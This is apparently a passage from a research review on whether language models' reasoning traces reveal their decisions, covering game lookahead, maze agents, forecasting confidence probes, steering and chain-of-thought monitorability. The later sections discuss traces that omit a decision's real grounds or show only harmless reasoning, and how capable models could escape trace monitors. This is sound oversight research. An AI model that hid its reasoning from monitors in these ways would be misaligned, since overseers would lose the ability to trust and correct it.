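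The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule did for all 13 models with enough data to fit. This is consistent with the turns where only one of the two rules was right, on which the myopic rule led 1,236 to 512. When the researchers fitted $\gamma$ to the data, it was nearly zero for every model. The no-tree rule did worse than the rules that used the trees, so the list of candidate moves in a trace helps predict the choice.

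People seem to play differently. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people look four to six moves ahead in this game, and a search model predicted people's moves better than a myopic one. The language models' deepest written line averaged 1.8 moves. Language models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no detectable difference after allowing for this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of depths is uneven, because the human figure comes from fitting a model to people's moves, while the language models' figure counts only what they wrote.

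### Pruning the lookahead

Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by the candidate move it discussed and how far ahead the analysis went. The researchers removed some paragraphs and made each model choose again without further reasoning. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Text removed | Moves changed, chosen move's branch | Moves changed, largest rejected branch |
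|---|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0–2.1% | – |
| Final decision and whole branch | 32.0–60.2% | 0.0–1.2% |
| As above, with depth-1 paragraphs put back | 2.5–4.5% | 0.0–2.1% |
| As above, with depth-2 paragraphs also put back | 2.1–3.7% | 0.0–1.7% |

Removing everything about the chosen move often changed the choice, which is good evidence that the text matters. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the deeper analysis has a negligible effect, because the depth-1 paragraphs alone restored nearly all the original choices.

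However, depth 1 paragraphs can contain the conclusion of deeper analysis. Suppose a model works through three replies to a move and then writes, in a separate paragraph, that the move looks strong. That paragraph counts as depth 1 because it names only the model's own move. Putting it back without the analysis still gives the model the conclusion, so the model doesn't need the analysis.

Resampling would be a better test. A researcher could cut the trace before the verdict, remove the deeper lines in half of the runs, and let the model write the verdict in every run. If the verdicts were the same with and without the deeper lines, those lines would probably have had little influence.

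### Extraction errors and borrowed evaluations

The fitted rules depend on GPT-5 having read the traces correctly. A person transcribed 140 traces by hand, and 75% of GPT-5's trees matched the hand transcriptions exactly. The typical mismatch was a single move. GPT-5 made more errors at greater depth, finding 97% of the moves at depth 1 and 84% at depth 4.

Such errors could hurt the full-tree rule more than the myopic one. In the example above, missing the reply that scores −2 would raise the full-tree value of X from −2 to 1, while the myopic value would stay at 3. Chen and colleagues checked their method by simulating moves from each rule and testing whether the fit could identify the rule that produced them, which it did for 12 of the 13 models. Those simulations treated GPT-5's trees as correct, so they don't test the effect of extraction errors. Still, GPT-5 listed 158 moves at depth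 3 or beyond, compared with the person's 164, and most trees were right or nearly right. These errors alone seem unlikely to have produced the myopic rule's lead.

The scoring rule is a bigger concern. When a model writes that a line of play loses, the full-tree rule applies the fitted score to the last position in the line instead of using that judgment. If that position scores as equal for both sides, the rule may predict the wrong move even though the model acted on its own lookahead.

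The myopic score also contains some lookahead, because an opponent with an unblocked three in a row after the model's move can usually win on the next turn. A model would avoid leaving that threat whether it simulated the opponent's reply or just counted threes. Chen and colleagues found that models giving more weight to the opponent's threats won more games, which is consistent with either method.

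A repeat of the analysis used a more general score, based on how many pieces each player has in every possible line of four. The myopic rule still did better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models, but $\gamma$ was no longer close to zero for all of them. It was 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.44 for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort. At 0.44, deeper positions make up nearly half of a move's value. Both scores are calculated from the pieces on the board, not from what the model wrote about the position. The results therefore show that an observer can predict most of these models' moves fairly well without their deeper lines. Showing that the models ignored those lines would require working back from the models' own verdicts.

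### The belief–action gap

An agent can also have the right information and act against it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b in a nine-by-nine maze drawn in text. The agent has to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal, moving one cell at a time. At every step it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, but not its earlier moves. The researchers can calculate the best move from every cell.

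They trained probes to read the agent's position, the key and the door from its activations, and treated the resulting probabilities as its beliefs. They inferred how much the agent valued each state from the moves it chose. The belief–action gap is the value of the best move under those beliefs minus the value of the move it made:

$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\,v(s,a') - \sum_s q(s)\,v(s,a)$$

Here $q(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, $v(s,a)$ is the value of the state that move $a$ leads to from $s$, and $a$ is the move the agent made. In an invented example from the paper, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

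Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent answered without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, the probe's exact accuracy in reading the agent's position fell from 35% to 13%. Okcu and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the agent's actions fit its beliefs better without making those beliefs more precise.

These measurements have other possible explanations. The probes read only the last three tokens before the action, and after a long trace the agent may represent the position elsewhere. The fitted values predicted 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. A better fit tends to shrink the gap whether or not the agent has become more consistent. The two sets of values were also fitted separately, so they may not share a scale, which is a common problem with values inferred from choices.

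More direct evidence comes from three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked the model separately about the grid in each case, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The model could therefore get this information from the prompt but may not have used it when choosing, though three cases are too few to show how often this happens.

The researchers also forced the model to choose a move at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 traces. The model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter. It changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. Only 14 of 682 changes coincided with a change in whether its stated beliefs about a nearby wall, the key or the door were correct. This may be because the grid shows all those facts, and the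 agent has to work out the route.

### Reasoning from another decision

Okcu and colleagues tested whether the text could redirect the agent by pairing the prompt from one decision with the opening of a trace from another decision that had ended in a different move. They did this 396 times, using the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the borrowed trace. When forced to choose, the model gave the borrowed trace's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the prompt's original move 0.13 to 0.17.

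The likely reason is that the trace contains its own description of the maze. Before the model settled on a move, 68% of its sentences were about reading the grid. A borrowed opening may state the agent's position in the other decision, and the model then continues from that position. The experiment shows that written text can override the prompt, but some of the effect may come from copied facts rather than the weighing of options. The effect of the shortest openings is also surprisingly strong, given that early in its own traces the model gave its eventual move a probability of only 0.35. The borrowed traces may have included many decisions in which the model strongly preferred one move early on.

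Adding one sentence could change the model's choice. Okcu and colleagues added "Wait, I should double-check this", followed by a claim that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time when the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had little effect, but those sentences expressed doubts or ethical concerns and left the model free to continue reasoning. Okcu and colleagues' sentence named the answer, and the model had to choose immediately, without checking the grid again.

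Editing activations worked much less well. The researchers could predict how decided the model was from its activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning, but pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push of equal size. Replacing all 12 tokens' activations in one layer with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases at best. Okcu and colleagues caution that other edits might work. Their edits left the rest of the trace untouched, so hundreds of earlier tokens that supported the original move could still influence the choice.

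## How a forecasting model's reasons and confidence compare with its internal state

The parcel agent answers "yes, probably" on Wednesday, and nobody can check the answer until Friday. A user deciding whether to rely on it before then has little to judge it by except how confident the model seems. Researchers measure that confidence in several ways, which can give different results for the same forecast.

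### Four measures of uncertainty

Suppose the parcel agent has finished its reasoning and is about to answer.

| Measure | In the parcel example | What it captures | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The model writes "80%" | The probability the model states | Ordinary API access |
| Token probabilities | "Yes" has a 97% chance of being the next token | How strongly the text so far leads to that word | Token probabilities, which some providers withhold |
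| Disagreement among repeated answers | "Yes" in 7 of 10 runs | How much the answer varies by chance | Many runs of the same question |
| Correctness probe | A classifier reads the activations and returns 66% | How often answers with similar activations proved correct | The network's weights and many forecasts with known outcomes |

Token probabilities depend heavily on the trace. If the trace ends with "so the parcel should arrive on time", then "yes" is almost certain to come next, even if the model wrote doubts earlier. Token probabilities also depend on wording, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on Friday can still split it between "Friday" and "on Friday".

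How often repeated runs of a model disagree depends on the temperature setting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran a forecasting model ten times on each of 296 questions at ten temperatures. The share of runs that gave the most common answer fell from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at the highest. Accuracy stayed near 37% over most of that range, so the extra disagreement didn't mean the forecasts were getting worse. Comparing repeated runs also can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

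Of the four, only the probe is trained on outcomes, so it can give football questions a low score just because past forecasts about football were usually wrong.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence prove correct. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts $N$ forecasts into bins by their confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin, $\text{conf}(b)$, with the share that proved correct, $\text{acc}(b)$. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts $n_b$ in each bin:

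$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)|$$

In one of Sarfati and colleagues' bins, the model's stated confidence averaged 0.93 and its forecasts were correct 70% of the time, a gap of 0.23. If that bin held a fifth of all forecasts, it would add about 0.046 to the total.

A low calibration error doesn't by itself make confidence useful. A model that is right 37% of the time could state "37%" for every forecast and have an error of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone choose which forecasts to trust. Researchers therefore also report a ranking score called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5.

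Replacing every "93%" with "70%" would reduce the calibration error but would not change the ranking score, as long as the order of the forecasts stayed the same.

### A probe against the model's stated confidence

Sarfati and colleagues mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. Its maker, Eternis, carried out the study with Goodfire, whose AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback.

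The questions came from a collection called OpenForesight. One, for example, is where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing. Most prompts contain a question, some background, up to five news articles, and instructions to give a short answer and a probability that it is correct. A language model then judges whether each answer matches what happened.

The prompt also explains the scoring rule, under which the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. Stating 0.93 when that chance is 0.70 lowers its average score by 0.23², or about 0.05 points per forecast, compared with stating 0.70. The model was still overconfident, with an average stated confidence of about 50% and an accuracy of 37%.

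The researchers trained a covariance probe to predict whether each answer would prove correct. Like the attention probe in *Reasoning Theater*, it reads the activations for many tokens at once. It also measures how different activations vary together over the text. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence.

However, the probe and the model's stated confidence both had a ranking score of about 0.76, so the probe was no better at distinguishing good forecasts from bad ones. Its probabilities were only closer to how often the forecasts were right. A developer might get much of the same benefit by checking how often the model had been right when its stated confidence was 93%, and reporting that figure instead.

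Sarfati and colleagues tested corrected confidence of this kind in a separate experiment on maths problems, using a model trained to state its confidence accurately. After correction, the model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked the answers better, scoring 0.93, while the best alternative scored 0.87.

The researchers conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The result for the 8B forecaster doesn't establish this, because the probe could have learned from the outcomes how much to discount the model's confidence. Other probes of the same activations ranked forecasts well but were also overconfident, so the good calibration came partly from the choice of probe.

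That choice may also have inflated the result. The researchers trained three types of probe at 36 layers and seven points in the text, or 756 combinations, and compared them on the same test questions they used for the main result.

They found better evidence of unstated knowledge in two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. Here they chose the probes using separate questions.

| Model | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated | Ranking, probe | Ranking, stated |
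|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Some of these traces contained a draft of the answer or the probability, which the probe could have detected. Without those traces, the ranking advantage was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, whose 95% confidence interval included zero. So GLM-4.5-Air's activations contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out.

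The information that probes find in the model's internal state may be mostly about the question. In the 8B forecaster, probes reached a ranking score of about 0.76 before the model began reasoning. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time otherwise. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that the articles point clearly to one answer, without detecting any judgment the model makes about its own forecast.

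### Removing one article at a time

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether traces reflect the evidence behind a forecast by removing one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They averaged the model's stated probability over three runs for each version of a prompt. They counted a removal as influential if it changed this average by more than 0.05, which 460 removals did.

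They then measured whether the reasoning had changed. Two traces from the same prompt already differ, so they first calculated how similar the original traces were to one another, then subtracted how similar the traces written without the article were to the originals. If the original traces were 60% alike and the new ones were 45% like the originals, the change would be 15 points. A result of zero or less meant that removing the article had changed the text no more than chance would.

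By this test, 107 of the 460 influential removals, or 23%, left the trace unchanged. Across all comparisons, the rank correlation between the size of the probability shift and the change in the text was only 0.22.

The similarity score combined shared words with matching sequences of characters, and neither measures meaning. If the parcel agent's trace changed from "snow is likely to close the road" to "snow is unlikely to close the road", the argument would reverse but the text would be nearly identical. The trace could also have credited an article in one sentence, with only that sentence changing when the article was removed. The hint tests measure whether a trace fails to disclose an influence, and an unchanged similarity score doesn't show that.

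Some of the article removals labeled "influential" could also have appeared so by chance. Suppose the stated probability varies between runs of the same prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1. The averages of two sets of three runs would then differ by more than 0.05 over half the time, even if the article had no effect. In those cases, an unchanged trace would be accurate. Sarfati and colleagues list this as something to check but report no figure for it.

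The count of 353 changed traces could also be too high, because random variation would push the score above zero about half the time even if removing an article had no systematic effect on the text.

The test can also miss influential articles, because the stated probability refers to whichever answer the model gives. If removing an article changed the forecast from "Friday, 60%" to "Saturday, 60%", the measured shift would be zero even though the answer had changed.

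### Inserting a false article

In the opposite experiment, the researchers added a misleading article written by Claude Sonnet 4 to each of 489 questions. Claude then judged whether the forecasting model cited the article in its trace and whether it accepted the article.

| What the model did | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Adopted the false evidence and cited it | 81.2% |
| Cited the false evidence but resisted it | 14.7% |
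| Adopted the false evidence without citing it | 2.5% |
| Neither adopted nor cited it | 1.6% |

A question counted as cited if any of its three traces mentioned the article. When runs are counted separately, 46 of the 1,227 that adopted the false evidence (3.8%) did not mention the article. The model was therefore easy to mislead, but its traces usually mentioned the article that had misled it.

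This looks far better than the 23% from the removal test, but the two figures measure different things. A judge looked for citations of the false article, whereas the removal test only compared wording. A false article is also likely to stand out because it is the only source supporting its answer, while a real one may repeat what the other four say. A fair comparison would require the same judge to check whether the original traces cited each real article whose removal changed the forecast.

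### A probe as a lie detector

Sarfati and colleagues also used a probe to follow these changes. Across all 1,792 removals and insertions, shifts in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.57 with shifts in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 removals where the trace did not change, the figure was 79%. The researchers therefore describe the probe as a lie detector for unfaithful reasoning.

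That name overstates what the probe can do. To see the probe's estimate change, a developer has to run the forecast with and without the article, and the stated probabilities from those two runs already show that the forecast changed. The probe doesn't identify which sentence in a single trace is misleading, or which article the model relied on.

Comparing the probe's correlation of 0.57 with the text's 0.22 also gives the probe an advantage. The probe's output and the model's stated probability both estimate the chance that the answer is correct, so they can be expected to correlate, while a similarity score has no such link to the stated probability. The 0.57 also includes the false articles, while the 0.22 covers only the removals.

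The result shows that the activations changed along with the forecast, while the wording hardly changed. This fits Macar and colleagues' finding that a hidden hint could have an influence through a reasoning trace that never mentioned it.

### Forecasts without reasoning

For forced answering, the researchers switched to a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They ran each question ten times with reasoning and ten times with an empty reasoning section, which forced the model to answer straight after the prompt.

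On the 302 main test questions, the forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer 67% of the time. On two question sets based on Al Jazeera's coverage, the figures were 64% and 56%. The model's confidence barely depended on reasoning either. On the main set, its confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main set and by less on the other two.

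Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are "largely fixed before reasoning begins". But for about a third of the main questions, or about 100, the usual answer was different after reasoning. Reasoning evidently changed many answers without improving them much, since a gain of 1.9 points amounts to about six more correct answers.

Their comparison of the model's leading answer before and after it wrote its reasoning helps explain why. When the first answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in only 4% of cases, kept it in 72%, and switched to another wrong answer in 24%.

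Some of the mismatches may be random, since reasoned runs don't always agree with one another, as the temperature experiment showed for the 8B model. Measuring the effect of the reasoning itself would require comparing one batch of reasoned runs with both the forced answers and a second batch of reasoned runs. If the two reasoned batches also matched only 67% of the time, the reasoning would have made little difference to the usual answer.

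The researchers also looked at how the model's probability was spread over possible answers before it reasoned. They measured this spread with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy is about 0.13 if the model gives "yes" 97% and "no" 3%, and 0.69 if it gives each 50%. The researchers sorted the questions into thirds by entropy.

| Spread of forced answers | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
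|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

The paper says that reasoning helps in the middle group and barely helps in the last, although the gain is four points in both. Using a classifier based on the spread and similar signals to decide when to skip the reasoning saved 30% to 47% of the generated tokens and kept accuracy within about one point.

The 23% figure for unchanged traces comes from the 8B forecaster and the 67% figure for matching answers comes from the 32B one, so the two results can't be combined into an account of one model. The study doesn't show whether the 8B model's forecasts were as settled in advance as the 32B model's, or whether the 32B model's traces change when articles are missing.

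The prompts also supplied the articles, so the model had read all its evidence before it was forced to answer. The parcel agent's early leaning can't reflect a carrier status it hasn't looked up yet. The study is therefore a better guide to the agent's last step, after the searches have finished.

### Uncertainty over the course of a trace

A single confidence figure can hide a rise or fall in a model's uncertainty as it reasons. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty at every token and treated the results as a time series.

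Their simplest measure is the entropy of the next token. Another is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the token that the model wrote. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9. A third estimates how much the probability would change if the network's weights were slightly different, which the researchers interpret as a sign of how well the training data supports that token. They calculated each measure for both the next token and the model's eventual answer.

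They then summarised each series by its averages near the start, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. If the parcel agent's entropy averaged 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 over the three parts, the series would slope downward. A classifier used these features to predict whether the final answer was correct.

The researchers tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On school maths problems, the classifier's ranking scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.81. When it used only the first 300 tokens, its best score was 0.80. On ProntoQA logic puzzles, it scored 0.52 and 0.55 for two models, close to guessing, but 0.80 for Llama 3.1.

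Traces that ended in a wrong answer usually had higher average uncertainty, and their uncertainty usually fell less as they went on. The paper's abstract describes a steeper decline in correct traces, but its discussion associates the steeper decline with incorrect ones. The detailed results mostly support the abstract. Uncertainty followed a straighter line in wrong traces for only some models, so linearity isn't a general sign of error.

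On one measure, unlike the others, wrong final answers appeared to have more support from the training data than correct ones did. So a model can write an uncertain trace and still end with a familiar-looking answer.

Peaks in token uncertainty are harder to interpret than averages. In one trace about rolling a die, Qwen3-0.6B's uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the surrounding level when it wrongly took "how much more likely" to mean a ratio. But the largest peaks came at the beginning of the trace and at the heading for the final answer, so a developer who looked for the highest peak would have found a formatting change instead of the mistake.

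*U-Space* (2026) tries to distinguish kinds of uncertainty within a trace by scoring every token on each of four categories, including ambiguity and incompleteness. In one example, the incompleteness score appears as the model describes what Shakespeare left unsaid. The score could mean that the model lacks information, or only that the text is about missing information. Both explanations would also be possible if a parcel agent wrote "the website doesn't give a delivery time."

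### Confidence across a series of tool calls

Confidence is harder to define for agents, because a sensible step can be part of a task that fails. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) asks for the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything so far, rather than judging individual steps. If the parcel agent states 60% after checking the carrier and 75% after checking the weather, both figures are forecasts of whether its final answer will be right.

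*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence can be poorly calibrated on long tasks. Halfway through, agents stated an average confidence of 77%, but they succeeded at only 31% of the tasks. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%, and the calibration error had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. These errors equal the gap between average confidence and the success rate, which happens only if confidence is too high in every confidence bin.

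Early uncertainty also predicted failure only weakly in that study, whereas Grünefeld and colleagues could identify many wrong answers from the first 300 tokens. This may be because a school maths problem includes every fact from the start, while an agent halfway through a search may not yet have found the page it needs to answer the question.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that tools which return evidence, such as web search, systematically make models overconfident. The parcel agent might become more confident after finding five pages about the road, even if all five repeat the same outdated report.

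One response is to estimate confidence from the whole run, not just the final action. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does this with token probabilities, and *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) does something similar for coding agents using their activations. In *Thesis Proposal*, Mao (2026) plans to label each step by type, such as searching or calculating, and to lower the confidence estimate when a tool returns something the model didn't expect. The labels would let a developer see whether low confidence matters more during a search than during a calculation, but the plan still needs testing on agents.

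Predicting failure more accurately doesn't necessarily help a developer decide when to intervene. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) changed agents' behaviour at different steps and found that measures that predicted failure more accurately did not produce larger improvements. The most uncertain step was also rarely a reliable guide to where a change would help. For example, if a carrier has lost a parcel's records, an agent looking for them may be very uncertain at that step, but prompting it to think again won't recover the records.

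### Changing confidence and watching the decision

All these measures predict something about an answer. Researchers can use steering to test whether a model also acts on an internal confidence signal.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with Gemma 3 27B. They gave it factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built a steering direction much as Esakkiraja and colleagues did, in this case by comparing 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with 25 on which the preference was slight. They then applied the direction to 500 new questions.

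Without this steering, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The researchers set the basic steering strength to 3% of the typical activation size and at most doubled it.

The direction clearly controls whether the model abstains, but it is less clear that it represents confidence. The researchers built it from the difference between the probabilities of answering and abstaining, so it could simply represent "choose the fifth option".

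The follow-up analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. This doesn't settle the question, because the measure of the confidence shift includes the probability of the abstain option. The model abstains when that option is the most probable, so the measure partly contains the decision it is supposed to explain.

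Kumaran and colleagues studied requests for help differently, by telling models to choose an answer if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold and otherwise to choose an option that meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. GPT-4o asked for help more often when the threshold was higher and on questions where its confidence had been low. It was also very cautious. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%, the instructions called for an answer, but it was as likely to ask for help as to answer.

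This is good evidence that confidence predicts when GPT-4o asks for help, but in this experiment the researchers changed the instructions, not the activations. The model also requested help only by choosing a number from a list, and no helper replied. Gemma rarely asked for help under the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most requests at the highest threshold.

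In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) studied what a model's stated confidence measures by having eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Kumaran later showed each model its answer and asked whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, with an average difference of 0.16 in ranking score. The difference was about as large in reasoning models as in others.

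A difference like this could arise even if the rating were purely an estimate of correctness. For example, if a model gave users every answer it rated above 70%, the rating would predict the decision perfectly, even though some highly rated answers would be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could explain. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a typical ranking score of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a score of 0.49.

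This check assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether its answer is correct. That assumption is reasonable when a model answers immediately. In reasoning models, stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons, so the check is weaker for those models.

A probe of Gemma 4 31B's activations just after its answer, before it was asked whether to abstain, predicted that decision with a ranking score of 0.94. A probe for correctness scored only 0.66, about the same as the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined. This model's activations therefore gave little sign of containing further information about which answers were right.

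Kumaran also built a steering direction from answers with high and low stated confidence, and removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. This test is more convincing than the one with Gemma 3, because the direction came from confidence ratings that the model gave before abstaining was an option.

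An agent can also respond to doubt by calling a tool. Some systems make that decision for the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one from 2024 that answers directly if the model's confidence passes a threshold and uses tools otherwise. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) changes a model's own rate of tool calls by steering along a single direction, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did, but that direction may not represent confidence. To test for a link, a researcher could take the direction that Kumaran derived from confidence ratings, use it to make the parcel agent less confident, and count how often the agent checks the carrier's status before it answers.

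## What makes a trace more or less informative

A trace can be a good guide to a decision in one experiment and nearly useless in another, partly because only some tasks require the model to write out steps to reach an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, for example, a probe could predict R1's answers at the start of the trace far better on recall questions than on multi-step questions.

### Why long calculations need text

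Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain this by the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. As a transformer processes text, information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down to an earlier layer. A result from the top layer can return to the lower layers for further work only through the output, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input.

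This limits how many steps the network can carry out in sequence. A network with $L$ layers can apply at most $L$ of them one after another before it writes anything, however long the prompt is. After it has written $n$ tokens, the limit for the next token is

$$(n + 1) \times L$$

With 80 layers, the limit is 80 before the first token and 8,080 after 100 tokens.

Suppose someone asks a model which county Leeds is in. It learned the answer in training and can give it at once. Now suppose the model has to track a parcel that changes vans ten times, using a prompt that contains the timetable for every depot. It can't tell which van the parcel will catch at the fifth depot until it knows when the fourth van arrives. If each connection takes ten layers to work out, an 80-layer model can follow only eight before it has to write down an intermediate result, such as the time the parcel reaches Carlisle.

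Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. A model asked about Leeds may first write two sentences about the north of England, but it doesn't need them, and nothing in the network's structure ensures that they reflect how it found the answer.

### Judgements that may not need text

Many judgements under uncertainty may be more like the question about Leeds than the one about the ten vans. The agent can assess the snow, the spare day and the carrier's record in any order before weighing them against each other, so a network can assess all three in the same layers and add up the results. The forecasting experiments fit this account, since written reasoning barely improved the accuracy of Eternis's 32B forecaster. If a model can reach its forecast without writing out its reasoning, it can also leave the real grounds for the forecast out of the trace.

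The four-button game shows why this shouldn't be applied too widely. Bayes' rule only requires a player to add up the evidence for each button, which a network could in principle do without writing. Yet extended reasoning greatly reduced the models' errors in using the evidence. Whether a task needs writing therefore depends on what a particular model has learned to do in its layers. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without reasoning tests this directly.

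The same distinction helps explain why models often fail hint tests. A model can adopt a professor's opinion without any calculation, so it doesn't need to mention the opinion in its trace. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that traces can still be useful despite such failures. It suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, not as a full account of its thinking.

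METR gave models clues to questions that they couldn't otherwise answer. According to its *June–August 2025 progress report*, when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use. This suggests that traces can help reveal complicated plans. They are much less helpful for detecting the influence of the neighbour's remark, which could make the parcel agent more pessimistic without any written reasoning.

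### Where the argument weakens

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, the words might not carry their ordinary meaning, because the structure of the network only ensures that some information passes through the text. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable because models learn from human language in their initial training, but they note that further training could make it less readable. The text could also contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures legibility (whether a reader can follow a trace) separately from coverage (whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

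As models improve, they can also do more calculation without writing it out. If a better-trained network needed only eight layers for each van connection, it could follow all ten within its 80 layers and would no longer have to write that calculation in the trace.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports evidence of this trend. It finds that models reason better without a trace when their base model, the network before any specialised training, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists OpenAI's figures for this average as about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. If a model gave every correct token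 the same probability, that probability would be about 40% for the first figure and 47% for the second.

Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets models compute for longer before they write each token. If a network ran its 80 layers twice per token, it could follow 16 van connections before writing anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September 2026 that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" (Fortune, 2026). The November analysis, which he co-wrote, lists architecture as one factor among several. The two statements are compatible because lower perplexity could make traces less necessary even if the architecture stayed the same.

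A model's ability to reason without a trace only indirectly measures how informative its traces are, because the model may keep writing steps it no longer needs. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but concludes that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. The Financial Express article *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that newer models can also alter their visible reasoning more easily. OpenAI links this control to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and to training on model-generated text.

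### Training models to write less

Developers pay for every reasoning token, so they have a reason to train models to write fewer of them. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested what this does to traces. They trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition maths problems, using three methods:

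- ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed length and rewards the model if what remains contains the right answer.
- L1 states a target number of tokens in the prompt and penalises the model for writing more or fewer.
- The group length penalty (GLP) compares several responses to the same problem and gives shorter correct ones a higher reward.

The researchers then tested the models on seven kinds of decision, such as whether a patient has diabetes, given some clinical measurements. Other language models saw one case with the trained model's answer and had to predict its answer to a similar case. They did this first without the trace from the first case and then with it. If $a$ is the share of correct predictions, the trace's contribution is

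$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

If the trace raises correct predictions from 60% to 72%, it supplies 12 of the 40 missing points, a gain of 30%.

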